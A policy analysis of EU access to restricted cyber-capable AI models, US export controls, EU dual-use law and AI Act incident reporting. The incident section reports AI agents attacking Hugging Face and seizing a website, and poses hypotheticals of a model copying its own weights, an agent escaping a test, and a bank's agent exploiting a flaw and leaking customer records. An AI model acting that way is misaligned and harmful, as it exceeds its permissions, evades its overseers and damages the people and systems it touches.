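On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing and had told the Commission over the weekend. Some outlets wrote as if ENISA already had the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, for example, said that ENISA had joined the group of organisations authorised to use it.

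Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quoted a source close to the matter who said the two sides still had to agree on "terms and conditions for future access".

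The accounts continued to differ in July, when Kroet reported that ENISA had gained restricted access through Glasswing. The Commission did not confirm this until 10 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was "now testing it" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The July article may have counted the offer as access, or ENISA may have had some access before it began testing. It is reasonably certain that ENISA had an offer by about 1 June and was using the model by 10 September.

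Some of the delay came from the European side. Digital Watch reported that the EU had to set up a mechanism with security safeguards before ENISA could use the model. The condition was reasonable because a break-in at ENISA could have given attackers a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The two sides also spent months negotiating how much access ENISA would get, and what kind, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

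An American export order in June added to the delay by leading Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide until the end of the month. Techzine reported that even then, Mythos 5 at first remained available only to approved American organisations. None of these accounts shows how much each cause contributed to the delay.

ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September. But the agency had already received earlier OpenAI models, so it probably did not have to negotiate everything again. A standing agreement that covers future versions could therefore save more time than any promise to process applications quickly.

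ENISA's agreement with Anthropic does not seem to guarantee access to later versions, because the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get it either, according to an insider cited by Techzine. The institute had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, months before ENISA.

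Neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing, according to The Next Web. If ENISA has a version that refuses many requests, its tests may show how well the safeguards work but understate what the model could do without them. ENISA's access does not extend to European companies, so an electricity company that wants to use Mythos still has to apply for itself.

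### The Action Plan and the planned Blueprint

The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July, while ENISA was still waiting. In it, the Commission complains that access to the strongest models increasingly depends on decisions by individual providers, often outside Europe. It accepts that safety can justify restrictions, but says the practice "often lacks transparency regarding the criteria" for choosing organisations and the process for admitting them.

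The complaint was fair about Glasswing, where Anthropic largely chose the partners itself. It is less fair about the programmes that now take applications, though OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gives each factor.

The Commission's main answer is a European Blueprint for structured access, which it is writing with ENISA. The Blueprint will be guidance on how providers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Commission promised it for the last quarter of 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December, so for now the Action Plan is the best indication of its contents.

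The Blueprint should set out access criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It should also explain how to identify these organisations, what security they need, and how to streamline access for those that qualify. Providers would give early notice of planned access programmes, and organisations given access to a model would share what they learned. The Blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

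The Blueprint will not create new obligations for providers. The Commission hopes it will complement the Code of Practice by identifying possible safeguards. If the AI Office accepted the Blueprint's criteria as evidence of good risk management, providers would have a reason to follow them. But the Action Plan does not commit the AI Office to this, so a provider that followed every recommendation could still face questions about whether it had admitted too many users.

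Under the Action Plan, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026 where organisations can test AI for cybersecurity. It will include simulated critical infrastructure, so that tests do not endanger real systems such as power grids. Participants must bring their own access keys for the models and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore help companies test restricted models safely, but only models they can already access.

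The Commission also warns that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. ENISA is due to start a pilot campaign in 2026 that matches critical open-source projects with sponsors, who could provide skilled staff or AI tools. A separate competition, the EU Grand Challenge, will support the development of an AI system that helps security teams throughout the repair process. These measures could matter more to many organisations than access to Mythos, because a company gains little from finding far more flaws than it can fix.

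The European Commission wants Europe to eventually have leading models of its own. It cites €200 million of EU funding for AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI by the end of the current EU budget. It estimates that building leading general-purpose models would take hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private. Until such models exist, European defenders will depend on foreign providers' access programmes or on weaker models.

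### An electricity company applies

Suppose an electricity company runs a regional grid for 600,000 customers in the EU and wants to use a restricted model to look for flaws in the software that controls its substations. Another company made the software and licenses it to grid operators across Europe.

| Step | OpenAI's programme | The Blueprint as described | Can the company foresee the outcome? |
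|---|---|---|---|
| Applying | Open to businesses where Daybreak is available | Covers operators of critical infrastructure | Mostly |
| Proving identity | OpenAI checks the organisation | Explains how to identify each kind of organisation | Mostly, because a grid operator is easy to identify |
| Purpose and risk | OpenAI weighs several factors | Lists criteria for each kind of organisation | Not with OpenAI; with the Blueprint, it depends on the final text |
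| Security | Extra requirements for GPT-6 Cyber | Sets security criteria | Partly |
| Decision | OpenAI decides, with no stated deadline | The provider decides, "without undue delay" | No |
| Refusal | No stated appeal for companies | No stated appeal | No |
| Later withdrawal | OpenAI can end access | Contingency measures at EU level | No |

The electricity company first has to work out whether it may test the control software, which it operates but does not own. OpenAI's general description of Daybreak allows work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. But OpenAI's answer to a question about systems that the user does not own mentions only explicit permission. The company would therefore be wise to get written permission from the software's maker before applying.

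The company also has to choose a tier. Daybreak Blue covers code review and would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, which may be enough. If the company wants GPT-6.2 Astra to attempt realistic attacks on a test copy of the grid, it will probably need Daybreak Red. It can read in advance how the tiers differ, but it cannot predict whether OpenAI will consider a regional grid important enough, or the company's security team skilled enough, for Red.

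The company would be an unlikely partner in Anthropic's Glasswing, because it has 600,000 customers, while an attack on a typical partner could affect 100 million people. That figure describes the existing partners and is not a minimum, so it does not rule the company out. The company could also apply to the Cyber Verification Program or, with an Enterprise plan, scan code with Mythos 5. But scanning requires the source code, and a grid operator that licenses its control software may have only the compiled program.

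The software's maker may be the better applicant, because it has the code and could fix any flaws for all its customers at once. But only the operator is likely to find mistakes in how the software is set up on this grid.

The Blueprint would help most before the company applies. It should list operators of critical infrastructure as eligible and set out the security they need, so that the company could prepare. If the Blueprint relied on the lists of important organisations that national authorities keep under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the company could prove its status in minutes.

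But the provider would still decide whom to accept. The company might take "without undue delay" to mean two weeks, while a provider with a long queue might take it to mean three months. Even if the company met every published criterion, the provider could refuse it because the provider had reached its limit on new users or distrusted a shareholder. The Commission's description does not require the provider to give its reason.

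### Published criteria and their risks

Clear criteria save work on both sides, because companies that do not qualify need not apply. The same criteria can also help attackers. A criminal group that knows exactly what a provider looks for could set up a security firm with a website, a few employees and a convincing description of its defensive work.

Publishing the criteria for access could help applicants cheat, but the risk depends on the criterion. A good statement of purpose is easy to fake, while a licence to run an electricity grid is not, particularly if a national authority confirms it. A provider could publish the kinds of organisation it accepts and the security they need, but keep its methods for detecting fraud secret. OpenAI's refusal to explain its identity checks is defensible because an explanation could help people evade them. Refusing to tell a well-known grid operator anything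 about why its application failed would be harder to defend.

Leakage becomes more likely as more organisations get access. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its account, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, roughly the original size of Glasswing, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 22%. With 200, roughly its size after the June expansion, it is 63%. If stricter security reduced the chance for each organisation to 0.1%, the figure for 200 would fall to 18%.

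These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider might care more about how secure applicants are than about how many there are. Leaked access is also much less serious than leaked model weights, because the provider can close the account once it notices the leak. But strict security requirements tend to exclude small hospitals and utilities with weak defences, which may need the most help.

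A deadline for decisions would let an applicant plan and, if necessary, turn to another provider. A provider that is still unsure on the last day will probably refuse, but a quick refusal can be more useful to the applicant than months of silence. The deadline would also have to allow for emergencies, because a grid operator under attack cannot wait 20 working days.

A provider can explain a refusal without revealing much about its checks. It could say that it had failed to confirm the applicant's identity, found the applicant's security inadequate or considered the proposed work too risky. An honest company could then correct the problem, though dishonest applicants would also learn something, but less than they would from a detailed account of the checks.

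An appeal is harder to design. A second reviewer at the provider could catch simple mistakes, such as errors in OpenAI's identity checks, but would apply the same policy as the first. ENISA or a national authority could establish whether the applicant runs a power grid, but would know less about what the model can do. ENISA would also be in an awkward position because it depends on the same providers for access to their models.

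Any published criteria would need frequent updates, and a list of approved models would soon be out of date. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. The Commission announced its Blueprint in July, and by October Anthropic had reorganised its programme. The Blueprint would last longer if it set requirements for kinds of work, such as reviewing code or testing attacks, and let providers assign each new model to those kinds of work.

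### Guidance or a binding duty

The most obvious criticism of the Action Plan is that it mainly offers recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, and The Record concluded that it has no legal force. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* notes that it creates no new legal obligations. A provider could ignore the Blueprint and reject every European applicant without breaking any rule in it.

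One reply is that a binding duty to grant access could discourage companies from releasing their models in Europe. A provider that had to admit every qualifying grid operator would risk one of them misusing the model or letting an attacker use it. The provider could avoid both the duty and the risk by not offering the model in the EU. European defenders would then be worse off than under a voluntary system.

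The history of Mythos offers some support for this. Anthropic initially kept the model from almost everyone, including most American companies, because it considered wider access dangerous. A European duty to admit more users would have conflicted with that judgement. But OpenAI sought European users in May, which suggests that at least some providers see enough benefit in Europe to accept some conditions. Nobody has tested how strict those conditions could become before a provider stayed away.

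The objection is much weaker against purely procedural duties. A large AI company could easily publish its criteria, answer requests by a fixed date and give a short reason for each decision, and it could still refuse anyone it considered dangerous. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for supervision, but this does not help a company that wants access to protect its own systems.

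Even a strict deadline for providers such as Anthropic would not necessarily have got Mythos to ENISA much sooner, because the EU also had to arrange secure access on its own side.

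## Export controls and sudden loss of access

Even an organisation that a provider has vetted and accepted can lose access to a model within hours if the provider's government orders it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. European law played no part in the order, and European users had to wait for the US government to reverse it.

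### The American order of June 2026

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

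The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence to export either model to any country or to give access to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, even inside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its weaker models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model, because they could be relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

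Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and gave access only to abilities that weaker models already had. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, considered the problem serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

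A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, even the government's approval did not make the outcome predictable.

The government eased the order in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence, and included foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

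By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported method, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. European users will be subject to the stricter filter, although no European authority took part in the negotiations that produced it.

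### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Madrid sends a question to a model in Virginia and reads the answer, the model stays in Virginia. Lawyers therefore doubted that export law covered most of what the order prohibited. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software falls outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

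*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that the department might control. The model's weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to use equipment for cyberattacks. Export law's coverage of access to the running model is the most doubtful, yet the order cut off that access. Rozenshtein still considers the overall legal framework plausible, and thinks the government could try to defend a general ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters did not work.

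The government could also argue that access lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. American rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a controlled release just because they could be used for distillation. This is a good argument about users, but it does not help Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the weights directly.

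The order's breadth raised another doubt. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners, even those from allied countries. The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

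An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Because the order is no longer in force, a court may never have to decide whether it was lawful. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other government departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". European customers should therefore plan for another such letter.

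### The European reaction

The Commission said it was assessing the order's effects and that such controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The EU then negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

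Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for more European control over AI, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Some experts wanted huge joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

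In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in August, some American senators also warned that customers may avoid building American models into critical work if the government can restrict those models at any time under unpublished requirements. They saw this as an opportunity for Chinese models, which are cheap and widely available.

### How Europe controls its own exports

European governments can also restrict exports of AI, but under narrower conditions. National authorities decide on licences under the Dual-Use Regulation. The Regulation's main list, Annex I, has more than 1,800 entries in ten categories, taken largely from international agreements. An exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item out of the EU, whoever the customer is.

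Annex I does not seem to have an entry for AI models or their weights as such. The update the Commission adopted in September 2025 added advanced computing chips and machines for making peptides, among other things, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists*. The entry closest to a flaw-finding model is 4D004, which covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". Roughly, intrusion software evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how the computer works.

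A general coding assistant that also finds flaws is probably not "specially designed" for this purpose, but a model that a company fine-tuned to write and deliver attacks might be. The test depends on why the developer built or changed the model, so it could give different results for two models with the same abilities.

The Regulation's "catch-all" clauses cover unlisted items, depending on their intended use. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority tells it that an item may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for certain military uses, mainly in countries under an arms embargo. If the exporter knows of such a use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

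This clause is Europe's closest equivalent to the American letter. It could apply to a protein-design model that the AI Act does not cover, because it is not limited to general-purpose models. But an authority could not normally use it to cut off every foreign user over a general fear of misuse.

A separate catch-all clause covers cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Such items are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunications systems. A model that only looks for flaws in code does not obviously fit this definition, but a tool that uses those flaws to read people's messages probably would. National authorities and the Commission decide case by case whether an unlisted item meets the definition, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU)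 2021/821* (2026).

The catch-alls also vary by country. Member states may require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds to suspect a dangerous use. Fifteen countries and part of Belgium do so for weapons and military uses, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). Nine countries and part of Belgium do so for surveillance. Ireland and Italy are on both lists, while France and Germany are on neither.

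Member states can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and 19 have provided for this. Germany's national list, for example, includes some quantum computers and equipment for intercepting telecommunications. If one country listed a kind of AI model, the others could require licences based on that entry, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This lets countries react without waiting for an EU-wide decision, but a company would have to follow up to 27 national positions.

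The type of authorisation affects how well a company can plan. An individual licence covers one exporter and one customer. A global licence can cover several items or countries, but each member state decides how to design it. General authorisations are the most predictable, because any exporter that meets the published conditions can use them. The most common, EU001, covers most listed items sent to ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. In 2024, EU general authorisations accounted for about two thirds of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications.

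National authorities refused 487 exports that year. For cyber-surveillance items, they issued 293 authorisations and 13 refusals. So refusals are uncommon, though these figures leave out exporters that never applied because they expected a refusal. For most European companies, uncertainty about whether they need a licence is probably a bigger problem than the risk of not getting one.

### A European model for a customer abroad

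Suppose a company in Dublin develops a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks to prove the flaws are real. A telecommunications company outside the EU, partly owned by its country's interior ministry, wants to use the model to test its own network. That country is neither under an arms embargo nor one of the ten EU001 destinations.

| What the authority must decide | Remote access | Sending the weights | Where authorities could differ |
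|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an export? | Unclear | Yes, if the weights count as software or technology | Whether using a model means receiving it |
| Does Annex I list the item? | Only matters if there is an export | Possibly, under 4D004 | What "specially designed" means for a trained model |
| If not, does a catch-all apply? | Only if there is an export | Depends on the customer's plans | Whether suspicion is enough |
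| Which licence fits? | Probably an individual one, if any | Probably an individual one | Conditions and processing time |

The company first offers access through an API and runs the model on its own servers in Ireland. Under the Regulation, an exporter includes anyone who decides to make listed software or technology "available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU. One authority might find that the company makes the software available because the customer can use all its functions. Another might find that the customer receives only answers, just as a user of a translation website receives a translation and not the program.

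No official EU guidance seems to settle this. The Commission's report on 2024 lists electronic transfers of technology and the definition of "exporter" among the topics national experts discussed, but does not give their conclusions. The second reading is probably more natural for a closed model, since the customer cannot copy, inspect or change it. Even then, an answer from the model might be an export if it contained controlled technology. Annex I exempts some technology on intrusion software when people share it to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, which would protect much ordinary defensive work.

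The location of the servers also matters, because a company that rented servers in the United States would send the weights out of the EU before the foreign customer logged in. In a recital of the Regulation, the European Union (2021) suggests limiting the paperwork for transfers to a cloud through general licences, global licences or common interpretations. A company can avoid this transfer by keeping the model on servers in the EU.

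The customer then asks to run the model in its own data centre, and the company agrees to send the weights. The weights now clearly leave the EU, but the authority still has to classify them as software or technology. Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, but weights are numbers that a program uses. It defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods, which fits weights only loosely. An authority would probably treat the weights and the code that runs them as one piece of software, since neither is much use without the other.

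If 4D004 covers the model, the company needs a licence whatever the customer plans to do. If not, the need for a licence can depend on what the company knows or suspects about the ministry's plans. Suppose the company has grounds to suspect, but does not know, that the ministry will use the model to break into journalists' phones. If the model counts as a surveillance item, the company needs a licence in Ireland. A competitor in France would need one for the same sale only if the authority informed it of the danger or it learned of the plan.

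The Regulation also controls technical assistance, which can include helping the customer install and adjust the model. Ireland is one of the few countries that extend this control to unlisted items, so the Dublin company might need permission for its engineers' help even if it could send the file without a licence.

A company might need a licence to send a model to one customer but not to publish the weights on the internet, where that customer can download them. This is because Annex I does not control software "in the public domain", which means software that people can pass on without restriction. The exemption makes sense for published research, since officials cannot license every reader, but it works badly for a dangerous model, and Europe then has to rely on the AI Act's conditions for release.

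The EU could use its overall evaluation of the Regulation, which began in June 2026, to clarify these points. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) describes the evaluation as a way to find shortcomings. A public consultation ran until 15 October. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said that changes might be needed to deal with new threats and reduce the burden on businesses. Saying whether remote access is an export would be a fairly easy start, because officials would not have to decide which models are dangerous.

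### Rules that leave out remote access

A government could settle whether its export controls cover remote access by applying them only to the transfer of model weights. For example, a country outside the EU could require a licence to install its strongest models abroad, but not to offer them through websites, apps or APIs.

A European bank could then keep using one of these models through an API, but the provider would need a licence to install it in the bank's data centre. This would be roughly the reverse of what happened in June, when the American government cut off people who only had remote access. Users could plan around such a rule more easily than around a private letter. But the rule would also push foreign customers towards sending their data to servers the provider controls, which a bank may have good reasons to avoid.

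Open-weight models would need an exemption, because a provider cannot get a licence for every download. Without one, European organisations could keep using the copies they already had but might not get later versions.

Europe could also exclude remote access from its controls. Companies would no longer have to work out whether each foreign user needs a licence, and they could still watch for misuse and close accounts. But a hostile customer can do serious harm with a flaw-finding model without holding its weights. A narrower exclusion could keep the catch-all controls for customers that an authority has named.

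### Preparing for the next cut-off

European law can make Europe's response predictable when a foreign decision cuts off access to an AI model, but it cannot make the decision itself predictable. The European Commission wants the Blueprint's contingency measures to define what the EU does after a cut-off. The Commission's Action Plan does not yet name these measures, so a grid operator cannot tell whether to expect a replacement model, technical help or only advice.

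Useful measures would have to work within hours, since Anthropic's customers had no warning. The EU could keep a list of tested substitutes for important defensive tasks and help organisations practise switching to them. In finance, DORA already requires banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. Staff also need to know how a substitute behaves before an emergency, because it may find different flaws or refuse different requests.

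The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which the EU and member states buy access together. A joint buyer could negotiate a lower price than a regional hospital could, and better terms, such as refunds, continued access to an older model and notice of changes where the law allows it. But no contract with Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5 running in Europe in June, because the company had to obey the order or face penalties.

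An agreement with the American government would address the cause more directly. Europe already gives American customers favourable treatment through the general authorisation EU001, which companies used for exports worth €8.6 billion to its ten destinations in 2024. The EU could ask for a similar authorisation that keeps American models available to vetted European defenders. Britain failed to get an exemption, which suggests that an authorisation would be hard to get during a crisis, so Europe would do better to negotiate one beforehand. Even then, a future administration could withdraw it.

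Using several suppliers helps much less if they depend on the same government. Suppose each of two models has about a 10% chance of being unavailable when a grid operator urgently needs one. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 1%. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance is a little over 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI share this kind of risk, since the American government influenced both companies' releases on the same day in June.

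A downloaded open-weight model is the most dependable substitute, because nobody can switch off a copy on a hospital's own computers. But it brings the safety problems of open release, and it may be weaker than the restricted model it replaces. A hospital that loses Mythos 5 for three weeks mainly needs to keep checking its software and fixing known flaws, and an older model may do that well enough. The hospital would be at a greater disadvantage if attackers already had a much stronger model.

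If Europe had its own models, decisions about access to them would be made in Europe. The Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, with access to European supercomputers. It is also working with France and Germany on joint research, and is discussing a public fund that would invest alongside private companies. These projects may not produce a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws, and European developers would still rely heavily on American chips, whose export the United States also controls.

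## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

Tests before release show what a model can do with the tools and time that the testers gave it. Afterwards, users connect it to new tools, share ways around its safeguards and sometimes train it further, so a model that was safe enough at release may not stay that way. Providers of models with systemic risk therefore have duties that continue after release. Most of the details of these duties come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

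### What providers must watch

Article 55 requires providers to keep reducing risks and securing the model, and to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 does not explain how a provider should find out about misuse. Recital 114 mentions monitoring after release as an example of good risk management, but does not bind providers.

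The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, whose providers must have a written monitoring plan. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for that plan, three months before most of the high-risk duties start.

Samwald and colleagues ask signatories of the Code for "appropriate" monitoring of their models and list eleven example methods. A provider can pay people who find weaknesses, open an anonymous reporting channel, search known malware and public forums for traces of its model, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also monitor the model in any of its own products that use it. The provider of a model that finds security flaws might look for an account that scans hundreds of unrelated companies, which few honest security teams would do.

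An existing model can gain new abilities, for example when a user connects it to software that launches attacks automatically or uses far more computing power on each task. If such a change seriously weakens the provider's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the Code requires the provider to update its report to the AI Office within a "reasonable" time. If the provider makes such a change itself, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The provider must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

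To catch failing safeguards, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The exemption for models as safe as an earlier one also applies here.

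The Code treats the theft of a closed model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the model itself copied them out. An open-weight model's weights can't be stolen because they are already public, but its provider has no logs of what people do with the copies and can do little more than monitor forums, malware and sites that host modified versions.

### What counts as a serious incident

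The law firm Freshfields explains that an incident is serious under the Act if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include break-ins. The Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which suggests that signatories must report one. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that a break-in was not a serious incident if it hurt nobody and destroyed nothing.

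In 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), OpenAI also reported an incident to the Commission in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website in May.

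OpenAI did not formally report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

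Providers do not have to file separate reports on near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. They have to mention a near miss only if it seems connected to a serious incident, though it can also be a reason to update their report on the model. If an agent escapes from a test and engineers stop it just before it enters a hospital's network, the AI Office might not hear about it for months. Other providers could learn a lot from such a case, and reporting it would take much less effort than dealing with the accident it might prevent.

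Official guidance helps less than it could. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and includes indirect effects. But this draft does not cover the separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The template sets out what to report, but not how serious an incident must be to require a report. It also lacks a clear field to mark a report as initial, an update or final, as act legal points out.

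### Five sets of deadlines

The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. The analysis of causes can come later, and the provider can state what it does not yet know.

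Other laws have their own deadlines, which often apply to the same event.

| Rules | Who reports | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, for the AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm, including to fundamental rights | At least every 4 weeks until the provider resolves the incident; final report within 60 days after that | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
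| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month after that | Financial supervisor |
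| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the second report for a severe incident | National response team and ENISA |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing details as they emerge | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

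All five duties already apply. The newest is the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

### One incident under all five

Suppose a Portuguese bank uses an AI agent to find and fix flaws in its payment software, which another company made. The agent's provider hosts it, and the underlying model poses systemic risk. On Monday 11 January 2027, the agent exploits a flaw to gain unauthorised access, stops card payments for six hours and copies 200,000 customers' records to a public web page. The bank notices at 09:00, tells the provider at 10:00 and classifies the incident as major at noon.

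| Who reports | Law | First deadline | Minimum number of reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | DORA | Monday, 16:00 | 3 | Financial supervisor |
| Bank | GDPR | Thursday, 09:00 | 1 | Data protection authority |
| Provider | AI Act, through the Code | Saturday | 2 | AI Office |
| Provider, if NIS2 covers its service and the incident is significant enough | NIS2 | Tuesday, 10:00 | 3 | Cybersecurity authority in the provider's main EU country |
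| Maker of the payment software, if the flaw counts as exploited | Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after it learns of the exploitation | 3 | National response team and ENISA |

The first three rows almost certainly apply. Together they require six reports, each with its own deadline, to three authorities. If the last two rows also apply, the total is twelve reports to as many as six authorities. The provider must also tell the bank about the data breach, and the bank probably has to tell its customers.

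The total would be three reports higher if DORA did not replace NIS2 reporting for banks. DORA does not replace GDPR reporting, because the financial supervisor and the data protection authority protect different interests. It also does not replace the provider's report to the AI Office, because the DORA reporting duty falls on the bank.

A high-risk AI system in finance would be treated differently from the model in this example. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Act would require a separate report, in addition to the one under DORA, only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. The duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring start in December 2027, so this exception has little effect yet.

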